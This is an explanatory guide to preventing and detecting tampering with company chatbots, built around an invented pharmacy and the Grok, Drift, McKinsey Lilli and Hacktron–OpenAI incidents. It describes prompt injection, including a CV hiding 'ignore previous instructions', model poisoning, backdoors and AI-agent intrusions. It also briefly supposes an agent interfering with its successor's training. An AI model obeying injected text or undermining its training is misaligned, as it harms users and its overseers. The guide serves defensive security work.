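# Tampering with chatbot software: how to prevent and detect it, and who is legally responsible

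## What can be tampered with in a chatbot, and by whom

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots on company websites now run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large collection of text to continue a piece of writing. The rest of the chatbot consists of a chat window, a server, a page or two of written instructions, and connections to other systems. Tampering means changing a chatbot's code, instructions, model or data without the permission that the organisation's own rules require. Employees can do this, as can outsiders who break into the system. In May 2025, for instance, xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the written instructions of its chatbot Grok for a run of off-topic answers about South African politics.

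Much of the work of preventing and detecting such changes is computer security that banks and software companies practised long before chatbots existed. The language model adds a new difficulty, because no engineer wrote its behaviour line by line, so nobody can check it simply by reading it. Courts and regulators also have to decide how well an organisation must guard its chatbot and who bears the loss when a customer is harmed.

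### The parts of a working chatbot

An invented pharmacy chain has a chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a day. The chain rents the chatbot's language model from an AI company and accesses it over the internet. A separate supplier provides the chat window on the chain's website, and 40 employees can edit the chatbot's instructions.

A customer asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. The question first goes to the widget, a small program that draws the chat window in the customer's browser, and then to the chain's server code, which assembles a longer text for the model. That text begins with the system prompt, the instructions the chain gives the chatbot before any user speaks to it. These tell it to be polite, never recommend a dose, and send anyone with chest pain to the emergency services. The server code then searches a document store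 of leaflets, opening hours and returns policies, and adds the passages that seem relevant.

The whole bundle goes to the model, whose response depends on its weights, the numbers learned from the training data. If the customer asks about an order instead, the server code looks it up in the ordering system with an access token, a string of characters that lets any program presenting it use the system. The build pipeline, which plays no part in the conversation, is the series of automated steps that turn source code and third-party packages into the software that the chain releases.

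| Part | Who can normally change it | What a hostile change could do | How visible it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widget or app | The widget's supplier; the chain's web team | Copy what customers type, or show a false payment link | Moderate: anyone can inspect it in a browser, but few people look |
| Server code | The chain's developers | Remove safety checks, or send questions to a different model | High if every change goes through a shared record; low if someone edits the live server |
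| System prompt | The 40 members of staff | Reverse a rule, such as the one against recommending doses | High to staff who reread the text; customers see only the answers |
| Document store | Staff who maintain the content | Supply false facts, such as a wrong maximum dose | Low: one wrong figure among thousands of pages |
| Model weights | The AI company that rents out the model | Weaken refusals, or add hidden behaviour | Very low to the chain, which never holds the file |
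| Training data | The AI company; indirectly, anyone whose published text it collects | Give the next version of the model a bias or a hidden trigger | Very low |
| Access tokens | Administrators at the chain and at the connected services | Open customers' records, or give the chatbot powers it should not have | None in the chat; traces in the connected service's logs |
| Build pipeline | The chain's engineers; makers of third-party packages | Insert code that appears nowhere in the chain's own source | Low: the source code still looks clean |

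The system prompt is about the easiest part to change and to read, while the model is about the hardest. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, a guide from the company's security framework for AI, ranks an attack on the model's weights as potentially as damaging as an attack on the code of ordinary software. An attack on the weights is also harder to detect, because security tools can flag an altered line of code, but poisoned training examples leave no obvious trace in the finished model, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*. They say cruder damage is easier to detect. If someone sets weights to zero or adds random noise to them, the model's error rate jumps, and developers who saved earlier versions will notice. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a corrupted model elsewhere and swaps it in for the real one.

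The pharmacy chain can do little about either. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue from the same framework, assigns defence against poisoned data and tampering with the model's own source to model creators alone. It assigns defence against tampering with the software that puts a model into service to both the creators and those who build products on their models. The chain therefore depends on its supplier for two rows of the table, and it should find out what precautions the supplier takes before signing the contract.

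### Integrity, secrecy and availability

Security specialists try to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. *Information security*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see it, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. The pharmacy chain loses confidentiality if a stranger reads its chat logs, and availability if the chatbot goes down for a day. If someone edits the system prompt to make the chatbot recommend doses, the chain loses integrity. That loss is hard to notice because no data has leaked and the service is running normally.

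Integrity gets less attention than availability or confidentiality. An outage costs a company revenue the same day, so companies have a financial incentive to maintain availability. Banerjee and Aarne find growing work on keeping model weights secret, but no comparable framework for keeping models unaltered.

A serious breach can also happen without anyone tampering with the chatbot. Between 8 and 18 August 2025 an intruder used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent found on many corporate websites, to export large amounts of data from companies' accounts with the software firm Salesforce. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judged that the intruder mainly wanted credentials, because they saw the intruder search the stolen data for passwords and cloud-access keys. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew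 of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Drift's owner, Salesloft, issued its first notice on 20 August, asking customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) noted that it did not mention that the tokens had already been stolen.

Larsen and colleagues describe a theft in which no answers were altered. A customer who compared its chat widget with the approved version every hour would most likely have found nothing wrong. Conversely, encrypting every conversation does not stop an employee from rewriting the system prompt. A theft can still lead to tampering if the stolen token also grants write permission.

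NIST's glossary entry *integrity* collects more than a dozen definitions, one of which requires that data change "only in a specified and authorized manner". Under that definition, someone must have specified how the data may change. If the pharmacy lets 40 people edit the system prompt and has never written down who may change what, it will struggle to show that any particular edit was tampering.

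### Hashes, signatures and pull requests

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whether the file holds a single sentence or an entire model. According to NIST's *Digital Fingerprint*, changing one bit (the smallest unit of computer data) of the input yields a completely different hash. The pharmacy can store the hash of its approved system prompt and compare it with the hash of the running prompt in a fraction of a second. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether the change did any harm. An attacker who can replace both the file and the stored hash will avoid detection by this check.

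A digital signature closes that last gap. *Understanding Digital Signatures*, a plain-language guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the steps. The signer computes a hash of the file and encrypts it with a private key, which only the signer holds. The recipient uses the matching public key to recover that hash, computes a new one from the file, and compares the two. If they match, the recipient has the two assurances listed in NIST's *Digital Signatures*, that the claimed signer signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The scheme depends almost entirely on how well the signer guards the private key. The signature also shows only where the file came from, so it will still be valid if a hostile developer slips a bad line into the code before the company signs it.

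Pull requests deal with that earlier moment. Developers keep source code in a repository, a shared store that records every version. *About pull requests*, published by GitHub, the best-known service of this kind, explains that a developer works on a separate copy and then proposes to merge the changes into the main version. Colleagues can comment line by line, automated tests run, and a record remains of what changed and why. This process protects only what is in the repository. Many chatbots keep the system prompt in a database or an administration screen, where a member of staff can change it without a pull request.

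### Misled chatbots and bad decisions

When a chatbot misbehaves though nobody has altered any part of it, the usual cause is prompt injection, which people often call hacking. A user or a document gives the model instructions that its operator never intended. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may follow it. The code, system prompt and weights are unchanged, so comparing their hashes won't detect the attack.

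Prompt injection also needs a different remedy. Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers can prevent it by keeping data and commands strictly apart. David C argues that a language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and that a complete fix may therefore never come. The better course is to limit what a chatbot can do if an injection succeeds. OWASP (2026), a foundation that publishes security guidance, also treats the problems separately in its latest list of the ten main risks to language-model applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first, while supply-chain risks and the poisoning of data and models have their own entries.

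The distinction between prompt injection and tampering is less clear for documents the chatbot reads, because the model could respond identically to both. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot reads a manufacturer's public web page where a prankster has planted instructions. This is prompt injection, since the chain never controlled the page. If the prankster gets into the chain's own document store and plants the same words in a leaflet, it is tampering, and checking the leaflet against a hash of the approved version would reveal the change.

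An authorised change can also cause harm. A manager at the pharmacy might shorten the system prompt to save money, get every required approval, and drop the sentence about pregnancy without anyone noticing. Approval does not make the resulting bad advice any less harmful to the customer. Access controls could not have prevented this, but testing the new prompt might have.

Strange answers also don't prove that anybody tampered with the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in models, found that models can pick up exploitable flaws on their own by learning false shortcuts, such as a link between cows and grass. An attacker can use these flaws much like a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

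### Who does the tampering

The culprit may simply be a careless employee. One of the pharmacy's 40 editors might paste a draft into the live system prompt instead of the test version, or skip the approval step because it is late on a Friday. The editor means no harm, but the change is unauthorized and can do as much damage as sabotage.

A hostile employee may have a grievance, a political cause or a paymaster abroad. They already have legitimate access and, as Banerjee and Aarne stress, know where the monitoring has gaps. Executives are a harder case because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the review meant to catch them. Suppose the pharmacy's chief executive rings a developer at night and asks for the chatbot to promote the chain's own-brand painkillers by morning. If the company's rules require a second approval for everyone's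 changes, making this one without it is tampering, but if the chief executive has the last word, it is an authorised change, even if a bad one.

For an ordinary deployer, such as a pharmacy with a chatbot, criminals are probably a more likely outside threat than states. A criminal who alters the chatbot's widget can start collecting card numbers the same day and needs no knowledge of machine learning. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the outsiders most likely to corrupt a model, and they leave profit-seeking criminals off their main list because theft and ransomware pay better, but they are writing about the most advanced models and their use in government.

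The intruder may also be an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions by itself. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, an account by the security firm CodeWall of a 2026 intrusion, describes an agent that got into the database holding the system prompts of the consultancy's internal chatbot, with enough access to rewrite them. Agents make it easy to probe targets that would not have been worth a skilled person's time, such as a regional pharmacy. Banerjee and Aarne add that an agent might act on goals nobody gave it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. A more ordinary case is a coding agent that the pharmacy's developers allow to write to the repository. It can change the chatbot just as an employee can, so the chain's rules on permission need to cover it.

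## Controlling changes made by staff

### The Grok incidents of 2025

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X. In February 2025, users who looked at its system prompt found a new instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that an employee had added it without asking anyone at the company, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). He also said that Musk was not involved, that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, and that the system was working as it should.

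But the users caught the change only after it went live. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which reviewers missed the edit before a larger update went out. If reviewers did look at the edit and let it through, xAI had an approval rule that didn't work, rather than no rule at all.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the system prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. For several hours, Grok brought up a "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence, in replies to unrelated questions. One user had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and another had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Somebody then deleted many of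 the replies, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

Late on 15 May xAI posted an explanation, which VentureBeat printed at length. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's internal policies. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and it acknowledged that somebody had got round it. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers. Only the added checks would stop a bad edit before it reached users. Publication helps outsiders notice a change, although a published prompt doesn't prove which prompt is running, and a monitoring team shortens the damage.

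xAI did not say who made the edit, exactly what text it contained, or how it got past review. CNN asked whether the company had suspended or dismissed the employee and had no answer by the time it published. Even the phrase "rogue employee", which news reports repeated, came from one of Grok's replies on X, and a language model has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt.

Other companies could have learned most from knowing how the change got past review, but that detail is missing. If the editor changed the live copy directly, xAI needed to lock it. If the editor used an administrator's right to skip approval, xAI needed to remove that right. If a colleague approved the change without reading it, neither measure would have helped.

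Grok failed again in July, when it posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the posts to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update had restored old instructions, including ones to tell it like it is, not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", match the tone of the post and reply like a human. The code was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI's staff had to run experiments to find the lines responsible.

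xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. A few days earlier it had itself changed Grok's public instructions, telling the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). On the company's own account, then, July was a bad release and not tampering. A second signature would have made little difference unless the second person had also tried the new version on some extremist posts and read the replies.

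Two later Grok episodes do not seem to have involved edits by staff. When Grok began praising Musk extravagantly in November 2025, he blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions worded to provoke such answers, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. In August 2026 users put accusations and a call for Musk's assassination in their X profiles and got Grok to repeat them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* found no formal statement from xAI about it. The apparent absence of staff edits in these two episodes is weak evidence that xAI's added checks work, because the public only learned of the May edit from Grok's bizarre answers, and a subtler edit might have gone unnoticed for months.

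### A procedure for changing the prompt

Suppose the pharmacy chain keeps its system prompt in an administration screen that all 40 editors can open. One of them needs to add a sentence about a recalled cough syrup. At present, once the editor types it in and saves it, the chatbot uses the new version with the next customer.

Under a safer procedure, the chain first moves the prompt into the version-controlled repository that holds its source code. Other settings that affect answers, such as which model the chatbot uses and which documents it can search, should go in too, because a record of the prompt alone can miss a change. In April 2025, Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation, although xAI said its prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that xAI might have adjusted the model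 itself.

The editor then writes the sentence about the cough syrup in a pull request. Automated tests run a fixed set of questions through the revised chatbot, including some about doses, pregnancy and chest pain. The repository blocks the change until a second person approves it, who should be a pharmacist if the change concerns medicines. The approval covers only the exact text the pharmacist read, so it lapses if the editor alters a word afterwards.

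Writing the chatbot's prompt should be separate from releasing it. A small release program copies the approved version to the live chatbot, and no editor has a password for the live copy. An engineer who has to repair the live system requests access, which expires automatically after two hours. The repository, the release program and the live system send their records to a log in a separate account, and nobody who edits or releases the prompt can delete old entries.

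Emergencies need a quicker procedure. If a pharmacy chain's chatbot starts recommending dangerous doses at 2 a.m., the person on call should be able to switch it off or restore the last approved version without waking a pharmacist. Neither action lets anyone show customers new text, so a dishonest employee gains little by inventing an emergency. Occasionally the chain will need new wording immediately. One person can then release it alone, provided that it expires after 24 hours unless a colleague has reviewed it.

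When an editor leaves, the chain removes their access the same day, including any access tokens they created and any shared passwords they knew.

| Step | What it costs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | A few days' work to move the text; editors have to learn a new tool | The old administration screen still works, and someone uses it |
| Two-person approval | For ten changes a week at 15 minutes each, 2.5 hours of reviewers' time; delays when they are away | Reviewers approve without reading; administrators exempt themselves; one person holds two accounts |
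| Separate release | An engineer's time to build and maintain the release program | A developer keeps the program's password and releases changes by hand |
| Time-limited access | Waiting, especially at night | Managers renew access automatically until it is permanent in practice |
| Protected log | Little for storage; more for someone to read it | Nobody reads it, or one administrator controls both the chatbot and the log |
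| Emergency route | A person on call and a review the next working day | Staff label routine changes as emergencies, and the later review never happens |
| Removal on departure | An up-to-date list of accounts, tokens and shared passwords | Contractors are missing from the personnel list, so nobody notices that they have left |

Software has to enforce the approval rule. A written policy asking editors to consult a colleague would not have stopped the employee in Grok's February incident, who by Babuschkin's account meant well but didn't ask. Repository services can let administrators bypass the rule, and that exemption should be turned off.

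Shared accounts weaken several of these steps. If six members of the web team log in as "webteam", the log can't show which of them made a change. Anyone who also has a personal login can write a change under one name and approve it under the other.

A coding agent creates a newer form of the same problem. A developer could approve a change that they told the agent to write, so that two accounts have taken part but only one person. The chain should count the agent and whoever instructed it as one person. An AI reviewer can be a useful extra check, but the chain needs to know how well it works. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to what AI developers should tell regulators, asks companies to report what share of known bad behaviour such a monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

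### How much a second approver reduces the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 40 editors has a 1% chance each year of misusing their access or losing control of their account. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. If a single editor can change the live prompt, the chain should expect such an incident to put the prompt at risk in about one year out of three.

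With two-person approval, one bad account is no longer enough to tamper with the software. The chance that exactly one of the 40 accounts goes wrong is 40 × 0.01 × 0.99³⁹, or about 27%. Subtracting that from the 33% chance that at least one goes wrong leaves about a 6% chance that two or more do.

The 6% figure is too high if the two must collude. It includes years in which a thief steals one editor's password in March and another editor develops a grievance in October, too late for the two to help each other. If each bad editor is a danger for only one random month of the year, the chance that at least two of them overlap is about 0.6%. Those two would also have to find each other, want the same change and trust each other enough to make it.

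But 6% can also be too low, because it assumes the 40 accounts are independent. Editors in the same company use the same login system, often use the same model of laptop, and receive the same fraudulent emails. An intruder who takes over the login system controls both the writer's and the approver's accounts. If the chance of such an attack is 2% a year, it is more than three times as likely as the 0.6% overlap between two dishonest editors. An administrator who can create accounts can also act as both writer and approver by inventing a second editor. Approvers should therefore log in with something that the login system alone can't supply, such as a physical security key, and no single administrator should be able to issue both the account and the key.

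Careless approval may well be a bigger problem than either. If reviewers approve one hostile change in four, a single bad editor again has a fair chance of succeeding. With one attempt per bad editor, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.9975⁴⁰, or nearly 10%, even without collusion. Long prompts make this mistake easier to make. Platformer reports that the writer Drew Breunig read a 17,000-word system prompt for Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found many short passages that seemed to patch problems discovered after release. A reviewer who sees one new line of such a text can't easily tell how it will interact with the rest.

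The pharmacy can measure its reviewers much as Delaney and colleagues want developers to measure AI monitors. Every few months, a manager can submit a harmful edit to a test copy, such as a doubled maximum dose, and count how many reviewers notice. Each test takes an afternoon and will annoy some reviewers.

Having fewer editors also helps and costs less. With eight editors instead of 40, the chance that at least one misuses their access falls from 33% to about 8%, and the chance that two or more do falls from 6% to 0.3%. Most of the 40 probably only need to suggest wording, which doesn't require the right to approve it.

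### Orders from executives

None of these steps stops a person who can order everyone involved to skip them. In 2025 a user asked Grok about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and the answer was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer to the same question changed to "low fertility rates" (WUSF, 2025).

To test how far such interventions went, The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to versions of Grok running the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. Prompt edits were a fast and cheap way to make these changes. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*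 reports that some of them followed directly from Musk's complaints.

Where the owner has the final say, such edits are authorised, but outsiders may be unable to tell an edit that an executive ordered from one that an employee made without permission. In February, Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved. In May, xAI published nothing that would let anyone confirm or rule out an executive's order, and many people suspected Musk, who has often repeated similar claims about South Africa.

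The pharmacy's chief executive, who wants the chatbot to promote own-brand painkillers by morning, can also pressure a reviewer without accessing the software. The chain can make this harder by denying executives permission to approve or release changes, and by choosing approvers who don't report to the person requesting the change. For medical content, the chief pharmacist could have a veto that only the board can overrule. Each of these measures slows legitimate decisions, and a determined chief executive can still replace the approver or rewrite the rule.

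In that case, the only remaining control is a record of the change. The software should require a written reason and the name of whoever asked for the change, and send a copy to someone outside the chief executive's control, such as the board's audit committee. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, goes further and wants companies to tell the public when they adjust a model's behaviour by hand because of an executive decision, a news story or a regulator's inquiry. Few companies would welcome such a rule, but if xAI had followed it honestly, Grok's users could have distinguished Musk's editorial choices from an employee's unauthorised edit.

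### What AI companies say about their own insiders

The companies that build the most advanced models say fairly little in public about how they control their own staff. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, says that safeguards need to withstand malicious actors inside the company as well as outside it. Anthropic is more candid about the limits of its protections. Its risk report of February 2026, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, puts sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, a tier of protections it applies to some of its models. Anthropic says that defending against them would take security investments beyond what it has achieved so far. The insiders Delaney and colleagues have in mind are people such as employees who work with a foreign intelligence service, so Anthropic's admission doesn't mean that a disgruntled employee could easily alter Claude.

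xAI's published commitments are more general. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) refers to standards such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, which the company considers in annual reviews. These are broad standards for managing risk, and a company can follow them and still leave open who may edit a prompt at 3 a.m. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades the leading developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks. Even so, it found that they sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Without clear authority, a reviewer has no firm ground for refusing an executive.

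Companies have a good reason not to publish some details of their insider controls, since the details would also help an insider plan around them. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies send these details to regulators in a confidential annex. The annex would cover how many employees and contractors have each level of access, whether the company logs every use of its internal models, which operations need more than one person's authorisation, and how the company vets people for high-risk roles. It would also include security violations by staff, whether or not anyone meant harm.

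A deployer such as the pharmacy chain could ask its supplier for a shorter version under a confidentiality agreement. The deployer should find out how many people can change the model or its standing instructions, whether software enforces a second approval, and who can override it. A general assurance that the supplier follows industry best practice does not answer these questions.

Questions about staff access should cover contractors too. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a kind of access token. They were using it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning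 of it, but that the route had been open for several weeks. The contractors changed nothing, took no model weights and reached no customer data.

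## Keeping outside attackers from changing a live chatbot

Outsiders who can write to the live chatbot directly can change it without pull requests or approvals. In 2026 two groups of security researchers, both using AI, broke into systems at the consultancy McKinsey and at OpenAI, then told the companies how they had done it. Neither group reported altering a chatbot's answers, but an intruder apparently could have done so at McKinsey.

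### The intrusion into McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is the internal chatbot that McKinsey's consultants use to search the firm's research and analyse documents. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall used its AI agent to attack Lilli without giving the agent a password or any inside knowledge. By CodeWall's account, within two hours the agent could read and write to the whole production database, which serves real users. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the language-model usage cost $20.

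The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a server accepts requests from other programs. Of these, 22 required no login. One of the 22 recorded users' searches in the database and was open to SQL injection, in which text runs as a database command. McKinsey's programmers had taken the standard precaution with the text that users typed, but not with the field names, the labels that identify each piece of text. Price said McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. A widely used free scanner also missed it.

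CodeWall says the database held 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. The agent also found 95 configurations of prompts and models. Lilli's system prompts were stored in the same database, and an intruder could have rewritten them with a single command, without releasing new software. Lilli handles more than 500,000 questions a month, so a hostile instruction left in place for one day would have affected nearly 17,000 answers.

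CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March and says the firm closed the open endpoints the next day. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said the firm had fixed it within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data.

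Outsiders can't check most of CodeWall's figures because, as the security analyst Edward Kiledjian points out in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, the company published no screenshots or technical proof. The totals could be records that the agent read or merely row counts. Kiledjian finds the flaw credible, but he says CodeWall blurs the difference between what the agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied. For example, CodeWall listed 728,000 files, but SmarterX reports that a source close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the agent had reached only the file names, because McKinsey stored the files elsewhere. Kiledjian also thinks CodeWall goes too far in claiming that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", since that depends on what the database's owner has chosen to log.

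CodeWall had a reason to make the intrusion sound dramatic, because it sells automated security testing and its account ends with an invitation to potential customers. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* says the hack also served as a calling card. McKinsey had clients to reassure, and its statement covers client data but does not mention the prompts, so the public doesn't know whether anybody altered them while the flaw was open. Price says McKinsey's team read and amended CodeWall's post before publication, which makes major fabrication less likely. The flaw's existence is therefore well established, but the counts and the claim of write access to the prompts rest mainly on CodeWall's word.

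### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

Hacktron, another security start-up, got into OpenAI's systems in July 2026 through the company's public help forum. The forum runs on Discourse, a third-party open-source program that relied on an image-processing library with a serious flaw. The flaw let an attacker use a specially made picture to run commands on the forum's server. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the library's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the fix had not reached the forum.

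That flaw alone would have given Hacktron control of a help forum. The more serious weakness was in OpenAI's login system. Users could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and each sign-in produced an access token. C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude* explains that these tokens carried more permissions than a forum needs and also gave access to the user's accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

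Some of those users were OpenAI employees, and one had connected Codex to the company's private code repository. The researchers used that connection to submit a pull request with a harmless change to a README, a repository's introductory file, and then stopped. There is no sign that OpenAI accepted the change.

Hacktron went from its first look at the forum to the repository in less than 72 hours, according to The Hacker News. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three researchers, said in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that the job would have taken him two to three months without Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 had failed to produce a working attack on the forum. Anthropic released Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and the researchers got in the next day.

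Hacktron's whole campaign against such image software, which also covered Slack, Meta and others, cost under $3,000 in language-model use, according to *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026).

Trent stresses that people, not Claude, chose the target, found the login flaw and decided when to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* adds that the researchers had a version of Claude with looser restrictions for authorised security work. A criminal with an ordinary subscription might have got less help from Claude.

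OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's report. It told CBS News that it had narrowed the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. On 1 September it paid Hacktron $6,500. OpenAI said the award was for the flaw on its own side, "not the actions against Discourse", because its reward programme did not cover testing the forum.

C5N reports that OpenAI's later review found limited reads of metadata and of commits, the records of past changes to code. Hacktron says it never examined the source code. Both may be right, since a coding agent can read some of those records while preparing a pull request. Hacktron also gained commercially. In Zhang's *Partnering with OpenAI*, its chief executive announced that OpenAI had hired the firm to look for vulnerabilities, especially in connections to third-party services.

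### Direct changes and proposed changes

Hacktron got into OpenAI's private code, but it was further from changing a chatbot's answers than CodeWall was with Lilli. Lilli took its instructions straight from the database, so a changed entry would have taken effect with the next question. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo identifies this as the main design problem, because when prompts are ordinary data that the application can edit, anyone who can write to the database can change how the chatbot behaves. Hacktron could propose changes at OpenAI, but someone would have had to accept a hostile change, and it would then have had to be released, before it reached any user.

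Two-person approval is weaker than it looks, because Hacktron took over several employees' accounts and two can be enough to defeat it. We also don't know how well OpenAI's reviewers would have handled a hostile change, because Hacktron stopped before that was tested. Code review also doesn't stop an attacker from reading private data. The researchers said they could have read users' ChatGPT conversations and opened connected email and Slack accounts.

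### Six defences

If the pharmacy chain keeps its system prompt in the same database as its chat logs, as McKinsey apparently did, it should first secure whatever a stranger on the internet can reach.

The server should refuse any request without a valid login, unless an engineer has put the requested endpoint on a short public list. Forgotten endpoints then require a login by default. A pharmacy chain can't require a login everywhere, because customers need to ask about ibuprofen without opening an account. Its public chat endpoint should therefore only accept a message and return an answer.

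Besides requiring a login, a system needs to check whether each user has a right to see the records they request. Lilli apparently didn't make this check, so CodeWall's agent could also read individual employees' search histories. D'Angelo advises teams to look for this flaw and for code that builds database commands out of field names. Programmers can fix the second flaw by accepting only field names on a fixed list.

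The prompt should also be stored separately from chat logs and customer records. Programs log in to a database through accounts, much as people do, and each account can have different permissions. The live chatbot's account should be able to read the prompt and add entries to the chat log, but only the release program's account should be able to change the prompt.

The database has to enforce these permissions, because an intruder using SQL injection can bypass checks in the chatbot's code and do whatever the chatbot's database account can do. If that account can only read the prompt, the intruder can copy it but can't change it. The leaflets in the document store and settings such as the choice of model should also be read-only to that account. The work might take an engineer a few days.

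A digital signature protects the prompt even if permissions fail, for instance because an administrator's password leaks. Once a pharmacist has approved the text, the release program signs it with a private key kept in a separate service. The live server has only the public key. Each time it loads the prompt, it checks the signature, which takes less than a millisecond. If the check fails, the server refuses the text, loads the last valid version and alerts the person on call.

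The signature should cover the prompt, the model's name, the other settings and a version number. Without the version number, an intruder could bring back a prompt that the chain signed two years ago, before it added the warning about pregnancy. The server should refuse any version older than the one it last loaded. If staff need to restore earlier wording in an emergency, the release program can sign it again under a new number. Signing won't help against an intruder who controls the server itself, because they can switch off the check or send the model different instructions without touching the stored prompt.

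Fourth, a token should give access only to what its holder needs, at one service, for a short time. OpenAI's forum only needed a token that proved who was signing in, and such a token would have been useless in ChatGPT. Each service should also reject tokens issued for another service. The pharmacy's chatbot looks up orders, so its token might let it read one customer's orders for 15 minutes, but not change an address or issue a refund. Expiry is less useful now that attackers can work faster. The thief in the Drift case exported data over ten days, but an AI agent can copy a great deal in 15 minutes, while narrow permissions limit what any attacker can reach, however fast.

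Staff who answer questions on a public forum should use accounts that give access to nothing else, because a forum accepts files from strangers and often runs on code the company didn't write. According to Trent, Hacktron said that breaking into any other service on the same OpenAI login would have had the same result, so the pharmacy should also check its recruitment site and newsletter tool. It also needs a list of the connections employees have made between their accounts, because anyone who takes over a developer's coding agent gets the agent's access to the repository.

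The sixth defence is continuous testing. After every release, the pharmacy should run automated attacks on a copy of the chatbot filled with invented customers. One simple test calls every endpoint without a login and checks that only the public ones accept the request. Another tries to alter the prompt from the live chatbot's own account, and a third presents a forum token to the ordering system. If either of these last two attacks succeeds, the release should stop.

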